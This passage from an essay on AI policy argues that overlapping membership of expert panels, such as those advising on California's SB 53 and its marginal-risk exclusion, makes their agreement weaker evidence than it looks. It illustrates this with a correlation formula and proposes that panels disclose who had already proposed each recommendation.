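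| Markus Anderljung | Reviewer | Vice-chair for the EU Code; reviewed the survey of 76 experts |
| Janet Napolitano | Reviewer | Signed the Bellagio paper |
| Arvind Narayanan | Reviewer | Reviewed Britain's 2023 discussion paper |

Ho and his co-authors helped bring the idea of marginal risk into the federal report on open models, and Ho may also have brought it to California. In 2025 he advised the working group, which told lawmakers to centre their reasoning on marginal risk. The Assembly committee's September analysis quotes the group's advice when it explains how SB 53 defines catastrophic risk. The law excludes information a model provides if people can find it in much the same form elsewhere.

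Lawmakers added this exclusion late, as one of the changes meant to satisfy opponents, so the experts' idea also served the companies' interests. But the final wording is stricter than the federal test. Only sources "other than a foundation model" count, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous new model by pointing to an older one that gives the same help. Without this limit, risk could build up over several releases.

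Someone who has sat on several panels knows which arguments failed before and can explain technical ideas to the people drafting the law. The pool of specialists is also small, so if California had excluded everyone with a role in Europe or at an earlier workshop, it would have lost some of the people who understood the subject best.

However, agreement between reports can be weaker evidence than it looks. Bommasani and colleagues support their case for incident reporting by citing a federal advisory committee's recommendation, and disclose in a footnote that some of them helped write it, so a legislator who counts this as two expert groups in favour is counting some of the same people twice.

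A standard formula gives a rough idea of the loss. If n panels are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth about as much as this many independent panels:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between panels is 0.5, five panels provide as much information as about 1.7 independent ones (5 ÷ 3). The 0.5 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation between AI policy panels, but even a modest correlation greatly reduces the value of a fifth report that agrees with the first four.

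Overlapping roles can also create a conflict of interest without any payment. Someone who proposed a measure in one report has a reputation to protect when judging it in the next. Jessica Newman, a Berkeley researcher, reviewed the working group's draft and later endorsed SB 53 in Wiener's press release. Neither act was improper, but her endorsement is not an independent assessment of whether the law followed good advice.

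The Californian footnote is a good start. Conveners could do the same for every main recommendation by naming the members who had already proposed it, and then ask someone with no earlier role in the debate to write the case against it. An official who receives five reports in favour of audits can make a simpler check by comparing the lists of names before counting the recommendations.
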